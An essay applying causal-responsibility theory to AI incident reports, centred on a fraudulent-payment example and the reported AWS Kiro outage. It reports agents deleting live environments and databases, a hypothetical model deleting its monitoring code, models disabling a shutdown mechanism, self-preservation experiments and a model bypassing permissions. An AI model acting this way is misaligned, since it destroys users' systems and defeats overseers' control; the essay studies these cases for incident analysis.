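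Tesla's design also lacked a way to make the driver watch the road. Such a safeguard can prevent a crash only if the driver then responds, so on Wright's analysis its absence was a but-for cause only if a driver who was watching would have noticed the danger and braked in time.

Suppose the company replaces its filter and reviewer with an alarm and an operator. The alarm sounds when a payment looks suspicious, and the operator is supposed to respond by stopping the payment. On the day of the fraud the alarm is broken. The operator, who gave up responding to alarms months ago, would have ignored it. If L is 1 when the alarm is broken and O is 1 when the operator would ignore it, then:

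H = min(A, max(L, O))

Neither failure is a but-for cause of the loss, although correcting both would have prevented it. If only the alarm had been repaired, the operator would have ignored it, and if only the operator had been replaced with an attentive one, the alarm would still have stayed silent.

| | Independent safeguards | Chained safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harm gets through if | Both fail | Either fails |
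| Chance of this, if each fails one time in ten, independently | 1% | 19% |
| But-for causes when both have failed | Each failure | Neither |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | Each is a cause | Jointly a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |

An investigator who relies on the but-for test will therefore report fewer failures in the weaker design. If the developer supplied the alarm and the company employed the operator, each can truthfully say that its failure made no difference. The label "oversight failure" is still correct, because the company had no working check and one would have prevented the loss.

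### The driver who never braked

Lawyers have argued for decades over a puzzle with the same structure. A rental company fails to repair a car's brakes. The driver, who doesn't know about the defect, never tries to brake and hits a pedestrian. Neither repairing the brakes nor pressing the pedal would have prevented the accident on its own.

The puzzle comes from an Alabama case, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, but the court did not have to solve it. Justice Sayre (1928) wrote that the evidence on whether the brakes were defective was in "irreconcilable conflict". There was also evidence that the driver had sped across a crowded crossing without trying to brake. The court held that a rental company must take reasonable care to check its cars, to protect other people on the road as well as its customers. It sent the case back because the trial judge had refused two jury instructions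 that the company was entitled to. Wright admits that he and others had wrongly described the case as one in which the brakes were defective and the company escaped liability because the injury would have happened anyway.

Wright has given opposite answers to the puzzle. In 2011, as Fischer recounts, he argued that the driver's omission was the cause. Braking begins with the pedal and proceeds through the brake fluid to the pads, so the driver interrupted the process at its first stage and the defect had no effect. Wright now holds that the defect was the cause, not the driver's omission, because the defect had already ensured that braking would fail: "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process."

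Fischer doubts both answers. Wright had compared the driver to a fielder who catches a ball before it reaches a second fielder, with a window behind them. It seems natural to say that the first fielder saved the window. Saying so seems much less natural if a brick wall replaces the second fielder, because the window was never in danger. Fischer thinks the defective brakes resemble the wall, since they had no realistic prospect of working. The comparison does not support Wright's newer answer either, because nobody would say that the wall saved the window when the fielder had already caught the ball.

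Fischer also looks for the pattern that marks preemption. He can produce it by adding a variable for "the brakes failed", which is 1 only if the driver presses defective brakes. Holding that variable at 0 makes the driver's omission the sole cause. But the model then needs a direct link from the driver's omission to the collision that bypasses the brakes, and it is unclear what mechanism that link could represent. Without such a mechanism, both failures have the same status in Fischer's simple model, as causes under the 2005 definition and as parts of a joint cause under the 2015 one.

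Equal treatment also seems the better rule for the alarm and the operator. Treating the failure at the first stage as the cause would single out the alarm. If the cause is instead whichever failure happened earlier, the answer depends on whether the operator stopped responding before or after the alarm broke, which has little to do with why the payment went through. Fischer also notes more radical answers from legal scholars. Some would settle these cases by policy instead of a factual test of causation, and another argues that the braking case is not a matter of factual causation because it involves omissions.

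Further facts can break the tie, and Fischer's main advice is to use the causal model to work out which facts to look for:

- **Did one party have another way to prevent the harm?** If the driver could have steered around the pedestrian, the driver's conduct is the sole cause. In an 1898 case, a hotel had no fire escape and a guest who died had not looked for one, but other guests escaped through windows. Similarly, if the operator could have seen the payment on a screen and frozen it, the failure to do so is a but-for cause. The failure to respond to alarms still isn't, and only one of the two may have been a breach of duty.
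- **Did one failure bring about the other?** Fischer discusses a painter who throws a spray can into the trash without reading its label. The label warns about fumes but not fire, and the can explodes when the trash burns. Most people in one survey gave priority to the missing warning, perhaps because a conspicuous warning about explosions would have caught the painter's eye. If the operator stopped responding because the alarm went off constantly for no reason, a well-designed alarm could have fixed both failures, and the poor design is a but-for cause.

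Investigators of AI incidents should ask the second question routinely, since a system that produces too many warnings can train people to ignore them.

### Too many people failed to stop it

If omissions can be causes, there seem to be far too many causes, as with the hospital's 100 doctors. The company would have kept its money if the receptionist had happened to phone the bank, so that omission passes the but-for test just as the missing review does.

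*Graded Causation and Defaults* describes four positions on this, using a neighbour who does not water a homeowner's flowers in hot weather:

- Omissions are never causes, so only the heat killed the flowers.
- Omissions are causes in such cases, which makes every neighbour on the street a cause.
- Omissions have a secondary causal status, below that of the heat.
- An omission is a cause only if the person was supposed to act, for example because the neighbour had promised to water the flowers.

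The first position depends on a clear line between acts and omissions, which may not exist. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether someone who survives poison gas by holding their breath is doing something or merely not breathing. The same problem arises in software. One payment filter might send a signal only to block a transfer, while another sends an approval for every transfer it allows. If both let the same fraud through, it would be strange to say that only the second could have caused the loss.

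The fourth position is the usual reply to the objection, and Audita follows it by counting only omissions that breach a registered duty. This makes the causal finding depend partly on a norm, but that matters little for classifying incidents, because calling something an "oversight failure" is already a claim about a duty. The label will be the same whether an investigator calls the receptionist's omission a cause but leaves it out of the report, or denies that it was a cause.

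A list of duties also helps investigators notice people who do not appear in the log. Du and Chen simulated 74 accidents in which a machine struck a maintenance worker because nobody had issued the required order to halt it. All the commands that were issued complied with the rules. In every accident, testing one recorded step at a time put the blame on the innocent party whose command moved the machine. Language-model judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the experimenters included the party who had failed to issue the order among the candidates. Audita identified the missing order every time, but it had been given the list of duties.

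Many companies using AI agents will have no such list, or one with gaps. If nobody had the job of reviewing large payments, the investigator has to look further back, to whoever gave the agent access to the bank account without assigning a reviewer.

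## Normality and the choice of which cause to name

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has had its own dispute about an agent with too much access and no oversight. In December 2025 a service that lets customers track their cloud spending failed for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers also did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

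Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same issue could occur with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

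*Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, gives the opposite diagnosis, attributing the outage to the AI system's "malfunction". Software wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

### Three but-for causes

The reported facts need three variables besides the outage:

- **K**: Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment.
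- **B**: the engineer, and so Kiro, had broader permissions than Amazon intended.
- **N**: no second person stopped the change.

Outage = min(K, B, N)

All three were 1. If Kiro had chosen a repair that left the environment in place, the service would have stayed up. With narrower permissions, Kiro could not have deleted the environment. A second person would also have prevented the outage, assuming that person saw the problem and refused. Each condition therefore passes the but-for test. Amazon named a real cause, but on these facts "not AI" is false if it means that the agent's decision made no difference.

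It doesn't help to say that a person or another tool could have done the same. Let M be 1 if someone deletes the environment by hand:

Outage = min(max(K, M), B, N)

No person made this error, so M was 0 and the outage still depended on Kiro's decision. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* makes the same point, that a person could have made the error but didn't. Kiro's decision would fail the but-for test only if an engineer *would* have deleted the environment that day anyway, which Amazon has not said. Even then, Kiro's decision would still be a cause, because it would have preempted the engineer's.

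The same argument would also rule out the permissions as a cause. AWS had a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that Amazon attributed to a bug in its automation software, so outages can happen without a misconfigured role. That does not show that the role played no part in December.

Amazon's remark does support the general claim that such permissions are dangerous whoever or whatever holds them. That is a good reason to fix the permissions, and perhaps to mention them first. "Not AI" is then defensible only as a claim about which of several causes should be named.

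Amazon took a similar position in March 2026 after outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". But in that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer would have acted differently without the advice, the advice was also a but-for cause.

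### Identical equations, different verdicts

A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, so Fire = min(Match, Oxygen), and both are but-for causes. People nevertheless call the match the cause and the oxygen a background condition. Now suppose the fire starts in a laboratory chamber that scientists normally keep free of oxygen. The equation and the values are the same, but people would now be willing to call the oxygen a cause.

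A definition that uses only equations and values has to give the same answer in both rooms, just as it does for the unneeded antidote and the overdetermined payment. *Graded Causation and Defaults*, by Halpern and Hitchcock, calls this the problem of isomorphism. The paper also describes a problem of disagreement, in which people agree on what depended on what but still disagree about the cause. The Kiro dispute is largely of this kind, although Amazon has not confirmed every fact.

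Halpern and Hitchcock's solution builds on the normality ordering, Halpern's ranking of situations by how usual or proper they are. They call each complete list of values for the model's variables a "world". The actual world in the Kiro case is K = 1, B = 1, N = 1, Outage = 1. They rank worlds by two rough guidelines:

- A world is more normal than another if some of its variables have more typical values and none has a less typical one.
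- If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable, unless there is a reason to treat one departure as worse than another.

A factor counts as a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as the actual world. In an ordinary room, the witness for oxygen is a room without oxygen, which is less normal than what happened, so oxygen is not a cause. In the laboratory chamber, a lack of oxygen is normal, so oxygen counts as a cause.

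The ordering also ranks each remaining cause by its most normal witness, and people should be most inclined to name the highest-ranked cause. The ordering does not change the equations, so it has no effect on what would have happened without a given factor.

Grading causes by normality explains why distant causes seem weaker. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a lit match ignites rum on a ship, the ship burns, its insurer suffers a large loss, and a mentally unstable insurance executive commits suicide. The death depends on the match only if the rum, other flammable material, the insurance policy and the executive's instability are all present, whereas it depends on the insurer's loss given the instability alone. The loss therefore has a more normal witness and is the better cause.

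Amazon's leadership set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week. If that goal was the only reason an engineer used Kiro that day, it was a but-for cause of the outage. But it led to the outage only because the agent chose a destructive repair, the permissions were too broad and nobody else checked. The goal would therefore rank below the agent's decision as a cause, if destructive repairs are unusual.

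One party's state of mind can also change how another party ranks as a cause. Suppose Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Halpern and Hitchcock treat malice as less normal than Anne's negligence, and her negligence as less normal than Bob failing to notice the spill. The better cause is therefore Anne's negligence if Bob did not notice the gasoline, but Bob's malice if he meant to start a fire. By the same reasoning, a developer's negligently built payment filter ranks first when an employee unwittingly passes on a false invoice but second when the employee is a thief, even though the filter is equally bad in both cases.

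### Kiro under two orderings

Amazon's description suggests an ordering in which only the permissions were abnormal. An engineer who thinks a coding agent should never delete a live system to repair it might regard only the deletion as abnormal. The table compares each witness with what happened and treats everything else as neither more nor less normal than its alternative.

| Witness | Only the permissions were abnormal | Only the deletion was abnormal |
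|---|---|---|
| Kiro leaves the environment in place | As normal | More normal |
| The permissions are narrower | More normal | As normal |
| A second person stops the change | As normal | As normal |
| **Highest-ranked cause** | The permissions ("user error") | The agent's decision ("malfunction") |

Even under the normality ordering that favours Amazon, the agent's decision remains a cause, because its witness is as normal as the actual world. To rule it out as a cause, Amazon would have to claim that deleting the environment was *more* normal for Kiro than leaving it in place, which it is unlikely to want to say about a product it sells.

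Reportedly, AWS normally required a second approval. This suggests another ordering, in which the missing approval ranks first and the incident looks like an oversight failure. If all three conditions were abnormal, each witness corrects one departure and leaves the other two. The witnesses are then incomparable, so no cause ranks first until someone argues that one departure was worse than the others.

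"User error" is also vague about who erred. An engineer with broader permissions than expected may not have set them. If an administrator did, the error belongs to AWS as the deployer of the agent.

### Where norms for AI come from

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) distinguishes statistical norms, which describe what usually happens, from prescriptive norms, which are about what ought to happen. Prescriptive norms include moral rules, laws, institutional policies and functional norms, which concern how machines and living things are supposed to work. An engine that stalls violates a functional norm but not a moral one.

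Hitchcock and Knobe think that people combine these kinds of norm into a single judgement of how normal something is, partly because each kind is a rough guide to the others. Common behaviour is often acceptable, and people often do what they should. But this shortcut can mislead people into treating something uncommon as wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of schools that once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands.

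Statistical and prescriptive norms conflict in AI-assisted programming. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Of those surveyed, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. A missing check would count as ordinary if normality is judged by frequency, but as a lapse if it is judged by what developers think they should do.

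The norms that apply to an AI incident have several sources:

- **Usage policies.** Developers write rules for their users, and companies write rules for their staff, such as a requirement for two people to approve a change.
- **Default settings.** Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user configures it otherwise, Amazon says in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. A user who loosens the setting departs from the default, even if the developer expected many users to do so.
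- **Industry practice.** Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at another company, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands on live systems at all. By that standard, the problem may go beyond one misconfigured role.
- **Law.** This includes statutes and the standard of care that courts expect.

An investigator who calls something abnormal should say which of these norms it violated. Amazon's statement used the phrase "broader permissions than expected", but in it Amazon did not say who had expected narrower permissions or whether anyone had written that expectation down.

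### Experiments on rule-breaking and causal judgement

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. The problem would not have arisen if either person had not taken a pen.

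Participants rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for the same statement about the assistant. Halpern and Hitchcock report that when other researchers repeated the experiment, the averages were 4.05 and 2.51. When those researchers changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done nothing different.

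In another version, professors always took pens although the rules forbade it, and assistants never did although they were allowed to. Participants still tended to blame the shortage on the professor, so the rule mattered more than how often each group took pens. Moral views also affect causal judgements. People with opposing views on abortion and euthanasia disagreed along the same lines about what the people in a story had caused.

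The effect can reverse when either act would have been enough. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, used stories about two people called Billy and Suzy. In one, a motion detector goes off when both are in the room, and in some versions Billy is not supposed to be there. In other versions the detector goes off if either of them is present. A further experiment replaced broken rules with unusual events. Participants again rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the factor in question was the cause:

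| Norm | Causal structure | Factor followed the norm | Factor violated the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Both factors needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Prescriptive | Either factor enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Statistical | Both factors needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Statistical | Either factor enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Icard and colleagues had predicted the reversal. They suggest that people judge a cause by imagining situations and that normal situations come to mind more often. When people imagine the factor absent, they check whether the outcome disappears (necessity). When they imagine it present, they check whether it would bring about the outcome in general (sufficiency). If *c* is the normality of the factor and *a* the normality of the other factor, both between 0 and 1, then:

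Causal strength = (1 − *c*) × necessity + *c* × sufficiency

If both factors are needed, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is *a*, so the strength is 1 − *c* + *ca*. If either is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is *c*. Suppose permitted acts have a normality of 0.8 and forbidden ones 0.2, and that Suzy's act is permitted. When both acts are needed, Billy's strength rises from 0.84 to 0.96 if he breaks the rule, and Suzy's falls from 0.84 to 0.36. When either act is enough, Billy's strength falls from 0.8 to 0.2 if he breaks the rule, and Suzy's doesn't change.

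Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested a related prediction of this model: how much one factor's norm violation affects causal judgments depends on whether the other factor also violates a norm. They found this interaction for moral norms (1,000 participants) and for norms of proper functioning (3,000 participants). The experiments used people and simple devices, not AI agents.

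The Kiro outage would not have happened if any one of its conditions had been missing. Saying that someone misconfigured the permissions should therefore lead people to see the permissions as more of a cause and the agent's decision as less of one, even without new evidence about the agent.

In the original payment incident, by contrast, the employee's request and the agent's trained disposition were each enough for the agent to pay. If the pattern holds there, people will rate a thief's request as less of a cause than an honest employee's. Halpern and Hitchcock's grading does not predict this, because the request and the disposition share a witness, the scenario in which both are absent, and making the request more abnormal cannot lower that witness's rank. So the experiments are good evidence that norms affect causal judgement, but not that this ordering describes how. They also give investigators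 a reason to distrust their intuitions about overdetermined harms.

Participants may also be judging blame. Samland and Waldmann describe two theories of this kind. In one, people exaggerate the causal influence of those who break norms. In the other, people interpret "Who caused this?" partly as "Who is accountable?" To separate norms from blame, Hitchcock and Knobe propose stories in which breaking a rule has a good result, such as a doctor approving a forbidden drug that cures the patient. One of Icard and colleagues' stories had a good outcome, and participants still gave the rule-breaker a higher rating when both acts were needed, though the effect was smaller. Blame also cannot easily explain why breaking a rule *lowers* the rating when either act is enough. It may still account for part of the effect.

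Many researchers test theories of actual causation against ordinary judgements. According to *Following the FAD*, theories that use only the causal structure fit those judgements poorly, and theories that add defaults or normality, such as Halpern and Hitchcock's, have done better.

### Does normality belong in a theory of causation?

In *Cause without Default* (2017), the philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue against adding defaults to causal models. They say that the supposed pairs of cases with identical equations come from badly chosen models, that the idea of a default is unclear, and that the influence of norms reflects a general bias in which alternatives people think about. They think a theory of causation should not build in that bias. Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016) also criticises the arguments for adding a normality ordering.

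The point about badly chosen causal models is right for the antidote, where adding a variable solves the problem, as it did for the idle filter. Adding variables doesn't obviously help with the match and the oxygen, or with Kiro, because the parties could accept every variable and still name different causes. Blanchard and Schaffer can reply that the match and the oxygen are both causes, and that naming one of them is a separate activity. Lewis took this view and dismissed the usual ways of choosing one cause as "principles of invidious discrimination".

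Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people have the concept of a cause so that they can select among the factors behind an outcome. A student who fails a test would have avoided the grade if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher. Both statements may be true, but she can use only the first to decide what to change. On their view, people ordinarily tend to name as causes the factors that are suitable targets for intervention.

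By that standard, Amazon's response suggests that "user error" was not the only cause. After the outage, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which addresses the missing second approval. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a different accident from which the engineer Alexey Grigorev drew a similar lesson. A setup mistake on a new laptop led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to erase a live website and its database. Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks, which he could restore, by letting it carry out changes from start to finish.

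Some people will object that a normality ordering makes causation subjective. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this for actual causation, which they regard as a specialised notion for assigning responsibility after the event. They regard the equations as objective, and think they disagree with philosophers like Lewis only about whether "actual cause" belongs with the equations or with the selection of causes. An incident report can avoid the dispute by listing every cause the equations support, then naming one and stating the norm behind the choice.

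That arrangement also prevents double counting. Labels such as misuse and oversight failure already include a claim about a norm. If the causal finding depends on the same norm, a single breach counts twice, first to make someone a cause and then to make that cause a fault. The finding can also become circular if the norm itself refers to causing harm. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that their method works for a rule such as "professors may not take pens", because an investigator can tell whether someone broke it before asking what caused the problem, but not for "don't cause problems". A usage policy that only forbids using an agent to cause harm has the same defect.

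### Who sets the norms, and what happens when they change

A developer that writes the usage policy and chooses the default settings strongly influences what counts as a departure from the norm. Amazon built Kiro, put it into service and employed the engineer who used it. GeekWire observes that talk of AI-caused outages is particularly unwelcome to Amazon because it also sells such tools to its cloud customers. Before the March meeting about the shopping-site outages, someone deleted from an internal document a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw both versions.

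The choice of which cause to name also affects what readers take to be normal. The experiments in *Learning from explanations* show that people who know how an outcome depends on its causes can infer from an explanation whether the cited cause was normal. A reader who understands that the outage required both Kiro's decision and the broad permissions may therefore take "user error" to mean that the permissions were unusual, although the statement gives no evidence of how common they were.

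Halpern and Hitchcock answer such worries by arguing that people can defend or criticise a choice of norms on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to in court. This is a fair answer when both sides can see the evidence. Outsiders can compare Kiro's default settings with industry practice, but only Amazon knows how many of its engineers had similar permissions or worked without a second approval.

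Norms also change as people get used to agents. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". If that becomes usual, a missing review will seem less abnormal and people will name it as a cause less often, even though reviewing the code would be just as effective at preventing accidents. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised the same worry using the example of a homeowner who asks a neighbour known to be unreliable to water some flowers. He asked whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbour would be no less culpable, but that people would shift some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing them.

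A bad reputation could shift blame away from agents in the same way. If everyone expects agents to delete things occasionally, a deletion will seem normal and people will name whoever granted the access as the cause. As agents become more reliable, the same deletion will look like a malfunction. A database that records only the named cause could show a shift from "user error" to "malfunction" while agents were improving. Recording all the but-for causes, along with the norms in force at the time, would let later researchers distinguish a change in the accidents from a change in expectations.

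## Adding knowledge and intention to reach a label

The causal model of the payment incident is the same whether the employee is stealing or has been deceived, and whether or not the agent recognises the fraud. Suppose the company's files contain a note that the supplier failed an identity check, and the agent has instructions never to pay such suppliers. An agent that understands the note and pays anyway is misaligned, while one that thinks the note refers to a different supplier with a similar name makes a mistake.

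An analyst could add a variable, K, to record whether the agent recognised the fraud. If the agent would have paid either way, the payment does not depend on K, so K is not a cause of the loss under any of the definitions, even though the label depends on it.

The choice of remedy also depends on what the model knew and intended. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way around the filter.

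### Blame as expected responsibility

A factor's degree of responsibility is lower when more other things must change before the factor makes a difference. Chockler and Halpern add a person's beliefs to this measure by listing the situations the person considered possible before acting, with a probability for each. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across those situations, weighted by probability.

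Take a clerk who believes that the agent pays only when asked. The clerk sees two possibilities:

- The invoice is genuine, or a safeguard will stop the payment (98%). The company loses nothing, so the request has degree 0.
- The invoice is false and both safeguards will fail (2%). The loss depends on the request, which has degree 1.

The clerk's degree of blame is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. A thief who knows the invoice is false and thinks there is a 60% chance that both safeguards will fail has a degree of blame of 0.6. Both have an actual degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the agent was disposed to pay anyway, which neither of them knew.

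An agent's degree of blame can differ greatly from its degree of responsibility. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The degree of blame depends on which beliefs the analyst uses. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has no blame for a death those effects cause, judged by what the doctor believed. If the medical literature documents the effects, a lawyer can argue for using the beliefs the doctor *should* have had, which makes the degree of blame high. For misuse, the user's actual beliefs matter. A developer who never tested an agent on false invoices is better judged by what it should have believed, since otherwise a developer could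 reduce its blame by testing less.

This measure of blame still does not capture intention. A careless clerk who thinks a loss is 60% likely and forwards the invoice just to clear an inbox scores the same as the thief.

### What a person meant to bring about

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blame and intention separately. They measure the degree of blameworthiness by how much more likely the act made the outcome than an alternative would have, discounted for the cost of the alternative. Suppose a reviewer believes that skipping a check leaves a 10% chance of a loss and doing it leaves 2%, a difference of 0.08. If the check costs 1 unit of effort and the analyst sets the scale for costs, N, at 4, the discount factor is (4 − 1)/4 and the blameworthiness is 0.06. A larger N makes costs matter less,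 and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

Defining intention also requires a utility function, which assigns a number to how much the person values each possible result. Roughly, a person intends an outcome when they would have no reason to act if that outcome were already settled. Suppose a thief values getting the money at 100 and the trouble of asking at −1. Asking gets the money, so it is worth 99, and staying silent is worth 0. If the money were going to arrive regardless, staying silent would be worth 100 and asking would still be worth 99, so the thief would not ask. The thief therefore intends to get the money.

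The same check implies, awkwardly, that the thief does not intend the company's loss. Suppose the company would lose the same sum anyway through an unrelated error, but the thief still gets paid only by asking. Asking is still worth 99 and silence 0, so the thief would still ask. A form that defined misuse as intending harm in this strict sense would therefore clear most thieves. The form should also count it as misuse when a user intended the payment and knew whom it would hurt.

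Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner refine the rough test because people can have several sufficient motives. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where two people are having lunch. He wants both dead, and either death alone would be reason enough to plant it. If one death were already settled, he would still have a reason to act, so under the rough test he intends neither. Under the full definition, he intends the outcomes in the smallest set that would remove his reason to act if all of them were already settled. That set includes both deaths, so he intends both.

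Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure can assign little blameworthiness to each member of a group that is highly blameworthy as a whole. For example, if every fisherman in a fleet expects the others to overfish, each may have a low degree of blameworthiness for the collapse of the stock, although the fleet as a whole has a degree close to 1. The harms that Shah and colleagues call structural have this form. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using Chockler and Halpern's measures to divide the group's blame, but leave the details to further research.

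### Beckers on moral responsibility

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes a definition that applies to software as well as people. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **Control.** The agent had control over its action. For an AI system, Beckers counts any action that results from the correct operation of its program.
- **Causation.** The action caused the outcome, under his version of the NESS test.
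- **Knowledge.** The agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Failing that, it believed that an alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made its own action less likely to be the cause.

The second half of the knowledge condition covers people who know that the harm will happen anyway. If two assassins shoot and each is certain that the other will, neither raises the chance of death, so neither is blameworthy on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. Beckers finds this unacceptable, but he still puts the chance of the outcome first, because a person can make a harm certain while becoming less likely to be its cause. In his example, an assassin flips a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100% but lowers the chance that his own choice causes it from 60% to 40%.

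The accounts give different results for a thief who has discovered the agent's disposition and expects it to pay with or without a request. The table uses the earlier probabilities and ignores costs.

| User | Chockler and Halpern's blame | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | Responsible, according to Beckers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clerk | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Thief who thinks the agent waits to be asked | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
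| Thief who knows the agent would pay anyway | 0.3 | 0 | Yes |

Beckers gives the best answer in the last row. His answer in the first row is too broad for classifying incidents, because any increase in perceived risk, however small, makes the clerk responsible. He also proposes a degree of responsibility, which would be low for the clerk. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame and prior to it. Under any of these accounts, applying the label "misuse" requires a separate finding about what the user intended.

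### Can a model know or intend anything?

All three accounts need probabilities, and the test of intention also needs a utility function. Investigators infer both for a person from what that person does and says, but whether they can do the same for a language model is disputed.

Investigators can attribute knowledge and intention to an AI agent if they define both in terms of behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a model's motivations as simple factors that help explain its behaviour across many contexts. Similarly, "the agent knew the invoice was false" would mean that this assumption best predicts what the agent does when investigators change the invoice, the instructions or the chance of detection. Investigators can test that without deciding whether the agent has experiences or claiming that it deserves blame.

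The same post gives the sceptical reading and credits much of it to the researcher Jack Lindsey. A model may represent a belief at one point in a text and not at another. One circuit may drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it, so there may be no single answer to whether the model knew.

Experiments on self-preservation give the sceptics some support. *SurvAIval* (2026) gave agents pairs of scenarios that differed only in who stood to lose from a decision. In two pairs, agents acted to preserve themselves more often when they themselves stood to lose, as expected if they had a self-protective motive. In two others, a loss to other people also raised the rate, and agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. Saying that an agent "wanted to survive" would therefore summarise these results poorly.

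Models' descriptions of themselves are informative but hard to interpret. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) reports that models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples rated themselves as more harmful, and that their ratings recovered when further training realigned them. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, a post on the same study, leaves open whether the models were introspecting or had learned a self-description along with a misaligned persona.

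A behavioural reading of knowledge and intention is good enough for labelling incidents when one explanation predicts the model's behaviour across varied tests. When no explanation does, whoever fills in the form should mark the model's state of mind as unresolved.

### Model forensics

Researchers call the search for why a model took a troubling action "model forensics". The 2026 paper *Model Incrimination* sets out a short protocol and applies it in six test environments:

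1. Read the model's written reasoning and form hypotheses about why it acted.
2. Change a feature of the prompt or the environment and check what each hypothesis predicts.

The researchers have no known answer against which to check their conclusions about a model's motives, so they rely on independent experiments that support the same conclusion. Suspicious behaviour often has an innocent explanation. In one case, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that this instruction took priority over the maths.

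For the payment incident, the tests might look like this:

| Change | Prediction if the agent was confused | Prediction if it knew |
|---|---|---|
| State plainly that this supplier failed the check | It stops paying | It may still pay |
| Describe the case and ask what an agent should do | It recommends paying | It recommends refusing |
| Let it choose which payments a reviewer sees | It treats this payment like any other | It may leave this one out |

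The middle row is the most useful because the other two support only weak predictions about an agent that acts knowingly. Such an agent might stop paying once it could no longer claim to be confused, or it might see no need to hide anything.

Changing one feature at a time can mislead investigators in the same way as the but-for test. *Why did my model do that?* studied Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, as it edited an investor pitch for a surveillance company. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about the company's business. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this to 35%, and removing several motives together cut it to about 3%. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other motives had been removed. The model's stated reasons were a poor guide, since the motive with the largest effect was not the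 one it cited most.

Reading a model's internal activations has not yet solved the problem. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could predict if an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, so the tools may be more useful for detecting deception. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about a model's beliefs often include unstated claims about what it would otherwise have done. For example, "The model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate.

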